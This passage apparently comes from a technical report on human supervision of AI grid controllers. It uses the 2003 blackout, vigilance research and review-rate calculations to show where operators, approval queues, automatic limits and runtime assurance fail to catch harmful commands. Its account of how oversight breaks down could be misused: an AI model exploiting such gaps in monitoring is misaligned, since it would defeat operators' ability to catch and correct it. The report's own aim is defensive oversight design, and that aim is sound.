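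- **How quickly does harm follow a bad command?** Supervision needs a gap between the first sign of trouble and the damage, long enough for a person to understand and act. Morgan Lewis reports that NERC has already seen large customers cut their demand, or swing it rapidly, within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond. If AI controllers fail at that speed, only approval beforehand or an automatic limit can help.
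- **Do people go on checking after months of good advice?** If they do not, approval turns into a formality, and the watch may miss the one event it was there for.
- **How many people does a real watch take?** One operator beside an AI system that is doing the work of six may be unable to take over from it.
- **Would the monitor fail together with the controller?** A supervisor who relies on the same measurements, network and software as the AI may see a normal grid while it is going wrong. An automatic limit can have the same defect.
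- **What can staff undo from the control room?** The more they can reverse, the more mistakes a utility can afford to catch late, and the better the case for supervision.
- **Could the shift run the grid without the AI?** Every one of these arrangements includes an override or a fallback at some point, and an override is of little use if nobody on duty can do the work.

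## Whether a person can notice and act in time

For an operator to stop a mistake by an AI controller, four steps have to fit into the time before the grid crosses a limit. The operator must detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide on a remedy and execute it:

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(execute) < t(limit)

An operator has to notice a bad command and respond before equipment trips or suffers damage. This rarely takes less than a minute or two, because measurements take a few seconds to reach the screen and a careful operator rules out a faulty instrument before acting. The time available, from the bad command to the trip or damage, can be anything from milliseconds to hours.

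### Minutes, seconds and milliseconds

An overloaded line is the most forgiving case. Current heats the metal, which expands, so the line sags towards whatever lies beneath it. The heating takes time. If a line starts at temperature T₀ and would eventually settle at T₁, it reaches its limit, T(max), after

t = τ × ln[(T₁ − T₀) / (T₁ − T(max))]

where τ is a time constant, around 10 to 15 minutes for a typical heavy conductor. Suppose an AI controller steers so much power onto a line at 60°C that it would settle at 130°C, and the limit is 100°C. With a τ of 12 minutes, the operator has about 10 minutes. An alarm might appear within ten seconds. If the operator then needs two minutes to find the cause, two to choose a remedy and one to switch, about five minutes remain. But if the remedy is to turn down a power station that needs eight minutes to respond, the operator finishes two minutes late.

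Once motors start to stall, a local voltage collapse can take a few seconds. Other collapses develop over several minutes, and an operator may have time to act. Voltage falls when there is a shortage of reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields of lines and motors without doing useful work. Capacitor banks supply some of it, but their output varies with the square of the voltage, so at 90 percent of normal voltage they provide only 81 percent of their normal support. Low voltage can also stall motors, which then draw more current and pull the voltage down further. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, voltage rose too high instead, and the final sequence took about half a minute.

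A person cannot react to a short circuit in time. If a controller closes a breaker onto a line that a repair crew has earthed, a relay normally reopens the breaker in about a tenth of a second. A person needs roughly twice that long just to press a button when a light comes on, and the control-room screen would not yet show the fault.

The table applies this to some errors an AI controller could make. The times are approximate and depend on the state of the grid.

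| Error by the AI controller | Time before a limit | Could a person watching stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe switching plan for tomorrow's repair | Hours | Yes, by checking the plan |
| Too much power sent over one line | About 5 to 30 minutes | Usually, if the alarm works and a fast remedy exists |
| Capacitors switched off when voltage is low | Seconds to minutes | Only in the slower cases |
| Many batteries ordered to change output at once | Seconds | No |
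| Breaker closed onto an earthed line | Milliseconds | No |
| Wrong setting sent to a relay | Possibly months, then milliseconds when a fault occurs | Only by checking the setting before the fault |

There is plenty of time to correct the relay setting, but no alarm prompts anyone to look. The battery error would resemble the abrupt demand cuts by large customers that NERC has already seen. Two of these cuts, both at data centres, exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's 2026 reliability review.

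In approval mode, a command does not take effect until somebody has checked it, but the problem it was meant to solve continues during the check. If a line will fail in eight minutes and an operator takes ten to approve the right remedy, the approval comes too late to prevent the failure.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario is an unusually well-documented case of operators running out of time, although no AI controller was involved. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the events almost second by second.

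The trouble began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the high-voltage lines around Cleveland and Akron. As FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) watched a wider region and was supposed to warn utilities of dangers they might miss.

MISO was the first to lose its overview of the grid. At about 12:15 the error in its state estimator's result was too large, because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model, forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped in a neighbouring area, and the program failed again because the model still showed that line in service. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service, and 20 minutes passed before anyone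 telephoned the neighbour to check. MISO's tools were not fully back in automatic operation until 16:04.

FirstEnergy lost a 597-megawatt generating unit at 13:31, which forced the Cleveland area to import more power. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. The energy management system kept collecting valid measurements, but no new alarms appeared, and the system did not warn the operators that its alarms had stopped. NERC standards have since made such a warning compulsory.

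At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw all the expected processes running. But the alarms were still frozen, and the IT staff did not check with the control room whether they worked. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines as the paper kept scrolling, and there is no sign that any operator reported it.

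Three 345-kilovolt lines then failed within 36 minutes. Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05:41, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32:03 and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35. Their loads were below their emergency ratings, at 44, 88 and 93 percent, but each line had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall.

FirstEnergy's operators received warnings by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a brief trip on Star–South Canton, the line that would fail for good an hour later. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 and got a similar answer, and AEP's staff then decided to treat the relay evidence as a fluke. From 15:35, power station staff called FirstEnergy to report disturbances. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes. A FirstEnergy operator guessed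 that the fault was on somebody else's network. It was 15:42 before a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. At about 15:45, the shift supervisor warned a manager that they appeared to be losing the system.

By then, power from the failed lines had moved onto the 138-kilovolt network underneath, where sixteen lines would eventually fail. One of them, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for some 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. Two seconds later, at 16:05:57, the Sammis–Star line tripped and cut the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

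### The hour in which people could have acted

According to the investigators' models, the grid could still have survived the loss of any single component before the first of the three lines failed at 15:05:41. After 16:05:57, operators could no longer stop the cascade, so they had about an hour to act.

Detection took about 40 minutes of the available hour. The remaining 20 might have been enough to relieve an overloaded line, but FirstEnergy's operators still had to diagnose the problem, and the amount of demand they needed to cut was growing. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before that line failed, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts. FirstEnergy had few breakers through which it could disconnect customers remotely, and its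 plan for power cuts relied on sending out staff. Even with a correct diagnosis at 15:45, the company probably could not have cut enough demand in time.

AEP recognised an overload on the Star–South Canton line and at 15:35 asked for regional power trades to be cut by 350 megawatts. Such requests usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and most were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so operators spent part of the time confirming why this one was so large. The line tripped while they were still discussing it. Later analysis showed that the cut would have done little to relieve the overload.

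NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) objects to naming the failed alarm processor or the trees as causes, because people and organisations made the decisions that left both dangers in place. That is fair as a judgement of responsibility, but the frozen alarms still explain why detection took so long. An equally conscientious shift with working alarms would probably have known of the first failure within seconds.

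The final cascade was fast partly because of how engineers had set the relays. Many high-voltage lines have a distance relay, which divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is. A low result normally indicates a short circuit, but if voltage falls to 90 percent of normal and current rises to 150 percent, the result drops to 60 percent of its usual value (0.9/1.5) without any fault. The relay's third zone is a backup that covers faults far beyond the end of its own line, and it usually waits one or two seconds before it trips. Sammis–Star tripped on this zone although there was no fault. Thirteen other important lines did the same in under five minutes, some on second-zone relays that engineers had set to behave like the third.

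All these relays worked as set. Without them, the investigators thought, each overloaded line might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the whole deterioration could have taken between 15 minutes and an hour. That might have given people time to see what was happening and cut demand. Engineers can therefore sometimes give operators supervising an AI controller more time to act, but a relay set to allow overload for longer also lets equipment get hotter and may be slower to clear a real distant fault.

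### The 30-minute assessment, and how often the screens fail

NERC's standards now require the companies that operate high-voltage networks, and the reliability coordinators above them, to ensure that somebody assesses the grid's present condition and what would happen if a component failed at least once every 30 minutes. The state estimator and its simulations normally do this every few minutes. If they stop, the utility has to get the assessment done another way, for example by having its reliability coordinator run the calculation. In 2003, the rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after losing a component to restore the grid to a secure state, but the company did not routinely run the study that would have shown that the 30 minutes had begun.

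The present rule, which requires an assessment every half hour, would not by itself have caught the problem. The Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line, so a utility that finished an assessment at 15:05 could have met its 15:35 deadline and still learned of the first failure only after the second had happened. An AI controller that sent a command every five seconds would send 360 commands in that half hour. The assessment is useful against errors that build up slowly, but the operator needs working alarms for errors that develop faster.

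Those tools are reliable, but not perfectly so. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 events in 2024 in which a North American control room lost some or all EMS functions, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their network. Ten involved the state estimator or the program that simulates failures. The average outage in 2020–2024 lasted 77 minutes, longer than the hour FirstEnergy's operators had. Calculated availability was 99.992 percent, or about 42 minutes of outage a year for a single system.

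Software was the main cause of failure over those five years, followed by communications and maintenance. In one 2024 failure, operators in one control centre lost contact with the computers in another because a licence for the secure link had expired. In another, staff replaced a failed satellite clock, set the network time wrongly and lost the whole system. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, reviewed five losses of SCADA or EMS functions in 2025, down from eight the year before. The five lasted about 79 minutes on average.

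The counts probably omit some partial failures. Since April 2019, the mandatory standard has clearly required a report only when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for at least 30 continuous minutes. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) links that change to a 60 percent fall between 2018 and 2020 in reported losses of the state estimator and related simulations. An alarm failure like FirstEnergy's, in which measurements kept arriving, might not require a report today.

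None of the 42 events in 2024 caused a customer to lose power. A grid that was secure when the screens failed will often stay secure for an hour if nobody disturbs it. That is less certain if an AI controller keeps issuing commands while the screens are down, so a utility in supervision mode needs to decide beforehand whether the controller must stop when its supervisors can no longer see the grid.

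### What can act when people cannot

Relays handle faults, and automatic load shedding handles shortages that threaten the whole grid. To shed load, devices at substations measure frequency or voltage and disconnect a block of customers when it falls below a set level. They disconnect more blocks if it falls below further set levels. In 2003, fast load shedding helped to stabilise the parts of the north-east that kept their power, including most of New England.

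Northern Ohio had no automatic scheme to cut demand when voltage was low. The Task Force is not quite consistent about how much one would have helped. Its modelling suggests that the scheme might have cut enough demand, at or before 16:09:06, to reduce the overloads that spread the blackout, but elsewhere it concludes that neither people nor automatic action could have limited the cascade after 16:05:57. Both passages support installing the scheme beforehand, since it might have acted while Sammis–Star was still in service.

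These protections respond to the state of the grid, regardless of what caused it. A utility can also limit the AI controller's commands directly. A range limit might keep a hydropower unit between 20 and 80 megawatts, while a rate limit restricts how quickly the controller may change the unit's output. Rate limits are especially useful for human supervision because they slow a mistake down. If a line has M megawatts of spare capacity and the operator needs t minutes to respond, the controller should not be able to add more than M/t megawatts per minute to it. With 150 megawatts to spare and an operator who needs ten minutes, the limit is 15 megawatts per minute for all the controller's commands combined. Separate limits on each power station would not be enough, because ten stations could each stay within their own limit and still overload the line.

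The same limit also slows down correct responses. After a sudden loss of generation, the grid may need hundreds of megawatts from batteries within a second or two. Utilities can leave that job to fixed local controls and restrict only the AI's slower commands.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Fixed limits check each command without considering the rest of the network. Runtime assurance also calculates what the command would do to the network. Suppose three identical lines carry 1,500 megawatts into a city, 500 on each, and each can carry at most 900. Voltage is slightly high, and the AI controller proposes opening one line to lower it.

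1. The assurance program intercepts the command before it reaches the RTU.
2. It reads the state of the grid and checks that the measurements are recent and consistent. If they are not, it refuses the command.
3. It subtracts a safety margin from the limit. If measurements could be wrong by 20 megawatts, and demand could grow by 10 megawatts a minute during the three minutes that a fallback needs to take effect, the margin is 20 + 10 × 3, or 50 megawatts. The working limit is therefore 850.
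4. It calculates the flows after the command. Two lines would carry 750 megawatts each, which is acceptable.
5. It then simulates the loss of one more line, as the N-1 standard requires. The last line would have to carry all 1,500 megawatts, so the program rejects the command.
6. A simpler controller takes over the voltage problem. It keeps all three lines in service and switches on a reactor, a coil that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage.
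7. The program tells the operator which command it rejected and which limit the command would have broken. The AI gets its authority back only under a rule that the utility has set beforehand, such as a reset by the operator.

A simple range limit would have let this command through, because 750 megawatts is a permissible flow. An operator in supervision mode might have missed it too, since no overload alarm would have sounded when the line opened. The danger would have appeared only when a second line failed.

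The calculation takes far less time than a person would need, but its accuracy depends on the program's model of the network. A program that simulates failures across thousands of lines is harder to verify than a short list of rules, which engineers can check fairly thoroughly. It also depends on the same kinds of data that caused MISO's state estimator to fail in 2003. Those data are imperfect even on a well-instrumented grid. The Texas state estimator reached a solution more than 99.98 percent of the time in 2025, yet its most critical measurements were available only 92.4 percent of the time, according to Texas RE. An estimator can often fill such gaps from other readings. The assurance program still needs a rule for refusing when too many measurements are missing, and refusing is safe only if the fallback controller can operate without them.

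### Where automatic limits fail

People have to set the safe range beforehand, and they disagree about it. In August 2003, FirstEnergy rated the Sammis–Star transmission line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes for both normal and emergency conditions, while MISO and the neighbouring companies used 950 for normal conditions and 1,076 for emergencies. An assurance program would have allowed a flow of 1,200 if it used FirstEnergy's rating but rejected it if it used MISO's.

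Even an agreed rating can be wrong on a given day. FirstEnergy had calculated many of its summer emergency ratings by assuming that a wind of 1.9 metres per second would cool the lines, but at some places around Akron that afternoon the wind was 0.6 metres per second or less. Trees were a bigger problem than the low wind. The first three lines failed below their ratings, so a program that compared flows with those ratings would not have flagged the load on any of them. It could have rejected a command that left the grid unable to survive the next failure, but it could not have identified which line stood over a tree.

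A series of individually acceptable commands can leave a battery empty when the grid needs it. Suppose a battery holds 400 megawatt-hours, and an AI controller discharges it at 100 megawatts from three in the afternoon because the price is good. At each check the flows are within limits, but by seven the battery is empty, just as solar output disappears. This risk is serious in Texas, where Texas RE recorded evening falls in solar output of more than 15,000 megawatts in an hour and batteries that sometimes supplied over 9,000 megawatts as the sun went down. Engineers can prevent this mistake by making the program that checks commands enforce a minimum level of stored energy or look several hours ahead. But looking ahead requires a forecast, and a wrong forecast can make the program approve a bad plan or block a good one.

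A wrong limit can cause an outage by itself, as the distance relays did in 2003. Relays are much simpler than a program that checks an AI controller, but they provide the best long-run evidence on how often this sort of protection goes wrong. In 2024 North American utilities recorded 19,370 protection system operations and 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6 percent. Misoperations include unnecessary trips and failures to trip when needed. NERC found that there were fewer misoperations than in any of the previous four years, and that wrong settings and relay failures were still the most common causes. Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed that year.

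In Texas the rate rose to 6.0 percent in 2025, and errors in settings, logic or design accounted for about a quarter of the cases. Many of these errors come from people who had months to get a number right and colleagues to check it. The limits on an AI controller would need the same checking, repeated whenever a utility rebuilds a line, connects a large battery or changes a rating.

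## Whether people stay attentive and keep their skills

An operator with ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line has to notice the alarm, doubt the controller that caused the overload, understand the state of the grid and remember how to move the power by hand. People who supervise machines tend to get worse at all of these. They miss rare signals after a long watch (the vigilance decrement), check too little once a machine has seemed dependable (complacency), lose track of a process they aren't controlling (being out of the loop) and forget skills they no longer use. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) linked all four to removing people from direct control, and noted that the effects are greater when a system fails than when it runs normally.

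Most of the experiments are older than today's AI, and few of the people in them ran a power grid. The results apply to grid monitoring only to the extent that the people in the experiments were also watching a machine that is nearly always right.

### Rare signals

During the Second World War, trained British radar operators on submarine patrols missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second, and report when it skipped a step, which happened about once every two minutes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found a similar decline, with at least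 half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to restore people's attention. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that participants recovered fully when they took a half-hour break after the first half hour. A telephone message urging them to try harder also sharply improved their performance, but telling them to expect more signals during a "danger" period had no effect. Psychologists at Dalhousie University, in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), treat the telephone call as an interruption and report that urging people to pay attention made no difference. If they are right, telling grid operators on the night shift to concentrate achieves little, though interrupting them with a phone call may help.

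Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of real signals that a person reports, and F the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake, then sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful commands and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.9. Suppose this reviewer gets tired of raising false alarms and starts to flag only 0.5 percent of sound commands. If d′ stays the same, the catch rate falls to about 63 percent, although the reviewer's judgement is as good as before.

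Early experiments supported both explanations. Broadbent and Gregory found growing caution, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. The Dalhousie review raises another possibility, that people on a long watch stop looking part of the time. A utility might correct excessive caution by changing how managers treat false alarms, but an operator who has stopped looking probably needs a break.

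Staying attentive should be easier in a control room than with Mackworth's clock, because the alarms are audible and the work is more varied. People generally sustain attention better when listening than when watching. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed some signals throughout. But in another experiment, people watching three displays got worse from the first signal.

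The effect of event rate is more consistent. The more harmless events people have to inspect per hour, the more real signals they miss, even when the proportion of real signals stays the same. This is a problem for approval mode when an AI controller proposes thousands of commands a shift.

### Trust in a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to use a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its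 failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures well.

The participants had apparently moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more, which is often sensible. A system operator also has to deal with telephone calls, outage requests and the weather, and has little reason to look at an AI controller that behaves the same way every day.

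In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias leads people both to follow wrong recommendations and to miss problems that the software does not flag. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer at the same screen may add less safety than a utility expects. Training and instructions did not prevent it, so the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself.

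Many of the graders in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran checked every answer, but their session was short and the organisers had told them to look for errors. This is weak evidence that grid operators would stay attentive, since an operator might monitor the same controller for years.

### Taking back control

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this poorer grasp was the change from active to passive thinking. People learn more about a map by working out a route than by agreeing to one.

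Endsley and Kaber tested how much of a task people need to keep doing themselves. In the version Kaber and Endsley describe, 30 students tried to eliminate coloured boxes as they moved towards the centre of a screen, with one of ten levels of automation. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to the students without warning three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the students answered questions about what was happening.

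In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered better from automation failures if they had kept some part in carrying out the actions, and worse if the system let them queue actions well in advance. An operator who approves an hour of AI commands in one batch and then turns to other work is in a similar position. If the controller fails halfway through, the operator must first find out which commands it has already carried out.

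Operators need time to understand what a system is doing before they take control of it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator taking over from an AI controller in an emergency may have less time than that for the whole response.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have measured awareness among grid operators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes exercises in the laboratory's simulated control room with staff from four utilities. At intervals a trainer asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The scores missed some of the operators' thinking, because the operators moved quickly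 from noticing a problem to planning a response. One, for example, said that cutting demand would stabilise the system at first but that generation also had to increase.

The exercises did not compare operators with and without an AI controller, so they cannot show how much AI would reduce operators' awareness. But a utility could use the same questions to measure this, by pausing a simulation while the AI is in control and asking the operator to explain what the AI is doing.

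### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. The rest is mostly handling rare and difficult faults, which takes more skill than routine operation, and operators no longer get practice from running the system themselves.

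Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and made the process swing back and forth around it. Since physical skills deteriorate without use, an expert who only monitors may end up controlling the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, and people who learned it only in a classroom may never have understood it well.

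This problem can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned to run it by hand. Hangzhou's grid operators may be in this position now. Their AI assistant drafts plans for shifting load, but many of them have presumably written such plans themselves and can recognise a poor one. An operator hired in 2030 may have written such plans only on training days.

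Bainbridge also thought that monitoring a computer's decisions was an impossible task. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it. This objection is somewhat weaker for a grid, because an operator can use an ordinary power-flow simulation to see that a command would overload a line, without retracing how the AI chose it. The objection is stronger when the AI is trading off risks over several hours and no single calculation shows which plan is better.

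Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine until it could no longer do so. The pilots had not noticed the failure, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A grid controller could similarly hide a voltage problem by switching in one capacitor bank after another. The operator would see normal voltage until no banks were left and voltage suddenly dropped. The operator's screen therefore needs to show how much reserve the controller has used, as well as whether voltage is normal.

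Defenders of automation reply, with good evidence, that it frees people from routine work to attend to what matters. In the experiment with the boxes, students let the most boxes expire when they worked entirely by hand. They dealt with the most boxes when they chose what to do and the computer helped carry it out. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper also reports lower workload and better awareness at some of the higher levels of automation. Shenzhen's alarm filter could plausibly have a similar benefit if it keeps the right alarms.

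The US Federal Aviation Administration study *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) tested 16 certified air traffic controllers on simulated traffic. They worked with paper flight strips, electronic strips that warned of conflicts, or a fuller tool that also let them test plans. More automation generally lowered their awareness and raised their workload. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation and less traffic.

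The losses were most serious when the controllers were busy. In heavy traffic, the controller who normally assisted a colleague at the radar had to choose between helping and using the tool. Controllers also trusted the tool least when they needed it most. The controllers were new to the tool, so some of the extra workload might have disappeared with experience.

Bainbridge and the defenders therefore disagree partly because she is describing failures while they are describing ordinary shifts. Automation can make an ordinary shift easier and still leave people less ready for a failure, so a utility that measures only ordinary shifts will see the benefit but not the lost readiness. How much readiness grid operators lose is uncertain, because Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples, and published measurements of how quickly grid operators lose particular skills are hard to find.

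### Two thousand commands in a shift

Suppose an AI controller in approval mode proposes 2,000 commands in a 12-hour shift, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80 percent of the harmful commands and wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound ones, which is good performance for someone doing repetitive checks all day.

Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, so the reviewer has 21.6 seconds per command, without breaks. A harmful command arrives on average once in five shifts. The reviewer raises about 40 false flags per shift and 0.16 correct ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

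0.16 / (0.16 + 40) ≈ 0.4 percent

or about one flag in 250. If it takes five minutes to investigate each flag, the 40 false ones use up three hours and 20 minutes, and the time for every other check falls to under 16 seconds.

A reviewer whose flags have been false 249 times out of 250 has good reason to flag less, and colleagues who have to investigate the flags will probably encourage it. In the signal detection calculation above, cutting false flags from 40 a shift to 10 lowers the share of harmful commands caught from 80 to about 63 percent. Even at 80 percent, one harmful command gets through every 25 shifts, or about every 12 days at a desk with two shifts a day.

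Sorting the commands by consequence changes these figures. Suppose fixed rules select 100 of the 2,000 commands for human approval because they could do serious damage, such as opening a high-voltage line or disconnecting customers. The other 1,900 go ahead within automatic limits. Suppose also that the rules wrongly leave 10 percent of the harmful commands among the 1,900.

| | Reviewer checks all 2,000 | Reviewer checks the selected 100 |
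|---|---|---|
| Time per command | 21.6 seconds | 7.2 minutes |
| Share of reviewed commands that are harmful | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 560 |
| False flags per shift | About 40 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.4 percent | About 7 percent |
| Harmful commands that get past the reviewer or the sorting, if the reviewer catches 80 percent | 1 in 25 shifts | 1 in 18 shifts |
| The same, if extra time raises the catch rate to 95 percent | Not applicable | 1 in 34 shifts |

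Sorting makes the reviewer's job bearable, but it does not automatically make the grid safer. If the reviewer still catches only 80 percent of the harmful commands they see, more get through than without sorting, because nobody looks at the ones the rules misplaced. The reviewer has to catch more than about 89 percent for sorting to reduce the number that get through. That seems achievable with seven minutes per command, which is enough time to run a simulation and telephone a substation. If the automatic limits also stop nine out of ten misplaced commands and the reviewer catches 95 percent of the harmful commands they see, one gets through about once in 90 shifts.

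Some participants in workshops held by Faas and colleagues preferred a similar approach, concentrating on borderline answers or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI rather than checking everything. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful to the task. A reviewer who spends seven minutes on a difficult switching decision is more likely to feel they are doing so than one who clicks through a command every 21 seconds.

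### Remedies

Breaks have the best experimental support. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, the Dalhousie review describes an experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Utilities can provide such breaks cheaply if someone else covers the desk.

Rotating people between tasks is harder in a control room. Fallon found that operators already had trouble managing alarms and that moving between stations made it worse. PNNL suggests using the same terms at every station and linking help files to each alarm. Frequent rotation also helps operators stay alert but makes it harder for them to stay informed. If an operator needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid, rotating every half hour means that the person watching the AI spends half of each turn catching up. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt the monitoring often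 but move people between desks less often, with a proper handover each time.

Planted test events can help make up for the rarity of real errors. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see. In experiments reviewed in the National Academies chapter, people detected more signals when signals came more often, and those who had trained with frequent signals still did better later, when signals were rare. But when Baddeley and Colquhoun raised the share of targets from 2 to 36 percent, false alarms increased along with correct detections, so some of the gain probably comes from people being more willing to report a signal.

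In the example, five planted commands per shift among the 100 would raise the share of correct flags from about 7 percent to about two-thirds. They would also give the utility 300 tests of the reviewer over 60 shifts, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80 percent to within about five percentage points. In the same period only about 11 real harmful commands would reach the reviewer, and the utility might never learn of the ones that did no visible damage.

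Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would then distrust the system. A utility can reduce that risk by telling operators that it plants test commands and revealing each one immediately afterwards. It must also ensure that a test command cannot reach any equipment, even if an operator approves it.

Another remedy is to require operators to predict or choose an action before they see the AI's proposal. This restores some of the active thinking whose loss Endsley and Kiris blamed for poor awareness, and it keeps the proposal from influencing the operator's first judgement. It also takes more time. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The method can't work with 21 seconds per command, but it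 could work for a few difficult decisions a day, and operators could look more closely when they and the AI disagree.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, is developing AI for operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control. It covers AI that assists a person, AI that acts under supervision, and arrangements in which people and AI learn from each other. Learning from each other could help preserve operators' skills, since an operator who corrects the software has to work out a better answer. However, operators' feedback could also gradually train a controller away from robust settings, a risk that the Idaho laboratory identified.

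Regular manual operation is the most direct way to keep a skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. On calm days, a grid operator could plan one load transfer without the AI, using the usual simulations, and then compare the result with the AI's version. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe a more elaborate proposal, adaptive automation, in which control passes between person and machine as the work changes. Willems and Heiney, however, cite an experiment in which people who had to switch automation on during an unexpected surge of work made more errors in their other tasks. Scheduled manual periods avoid this problem, provided the utility cancels them when the grid is under stress.

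Operators can practise emergencies safely only in simulators. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses.

PNNL's current course follows a similar idea. It combines 12 hours of lessons and simulated events on assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action. The researchers record which displays an operator opens after an event, such as a generator trip, and compare them with an ideal sequence:

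content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of steps that appear in both sequences, FP is the number of unnecessary steps, and FN is the number of missing steps. An operator who opens four of the five right displays and one irrelevant display scores 4/6, or 67 percent. A separate score measures whether the shared steps came in the right order. If a utility repeated the test every year after introducing an AI controller, these scores could reveal a decline in skill before an emergency does. However, the formula would count an unusual but good route to the answer as an error.

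The laboratory has also designed AI literacy training, in which operators study a model's correct and incorrect classifications to learn where it tends to fail. This gives reviewers something more specific to look for than a general warning not to trust the software. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to test the course before relying on it. A suitable test would insert errors into the AI's advice during a busy simulated shift weeks after the course, when operators no longer expect them.

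## How many people a 24-hour watch needs

Operators leave the desk for rest breaks, simulator training and practice at manual control, and someone else has to cover for them. A utility that promises to have a person watching its AI controller at all times therefore has to employ several people for each desk.

### From hours to people

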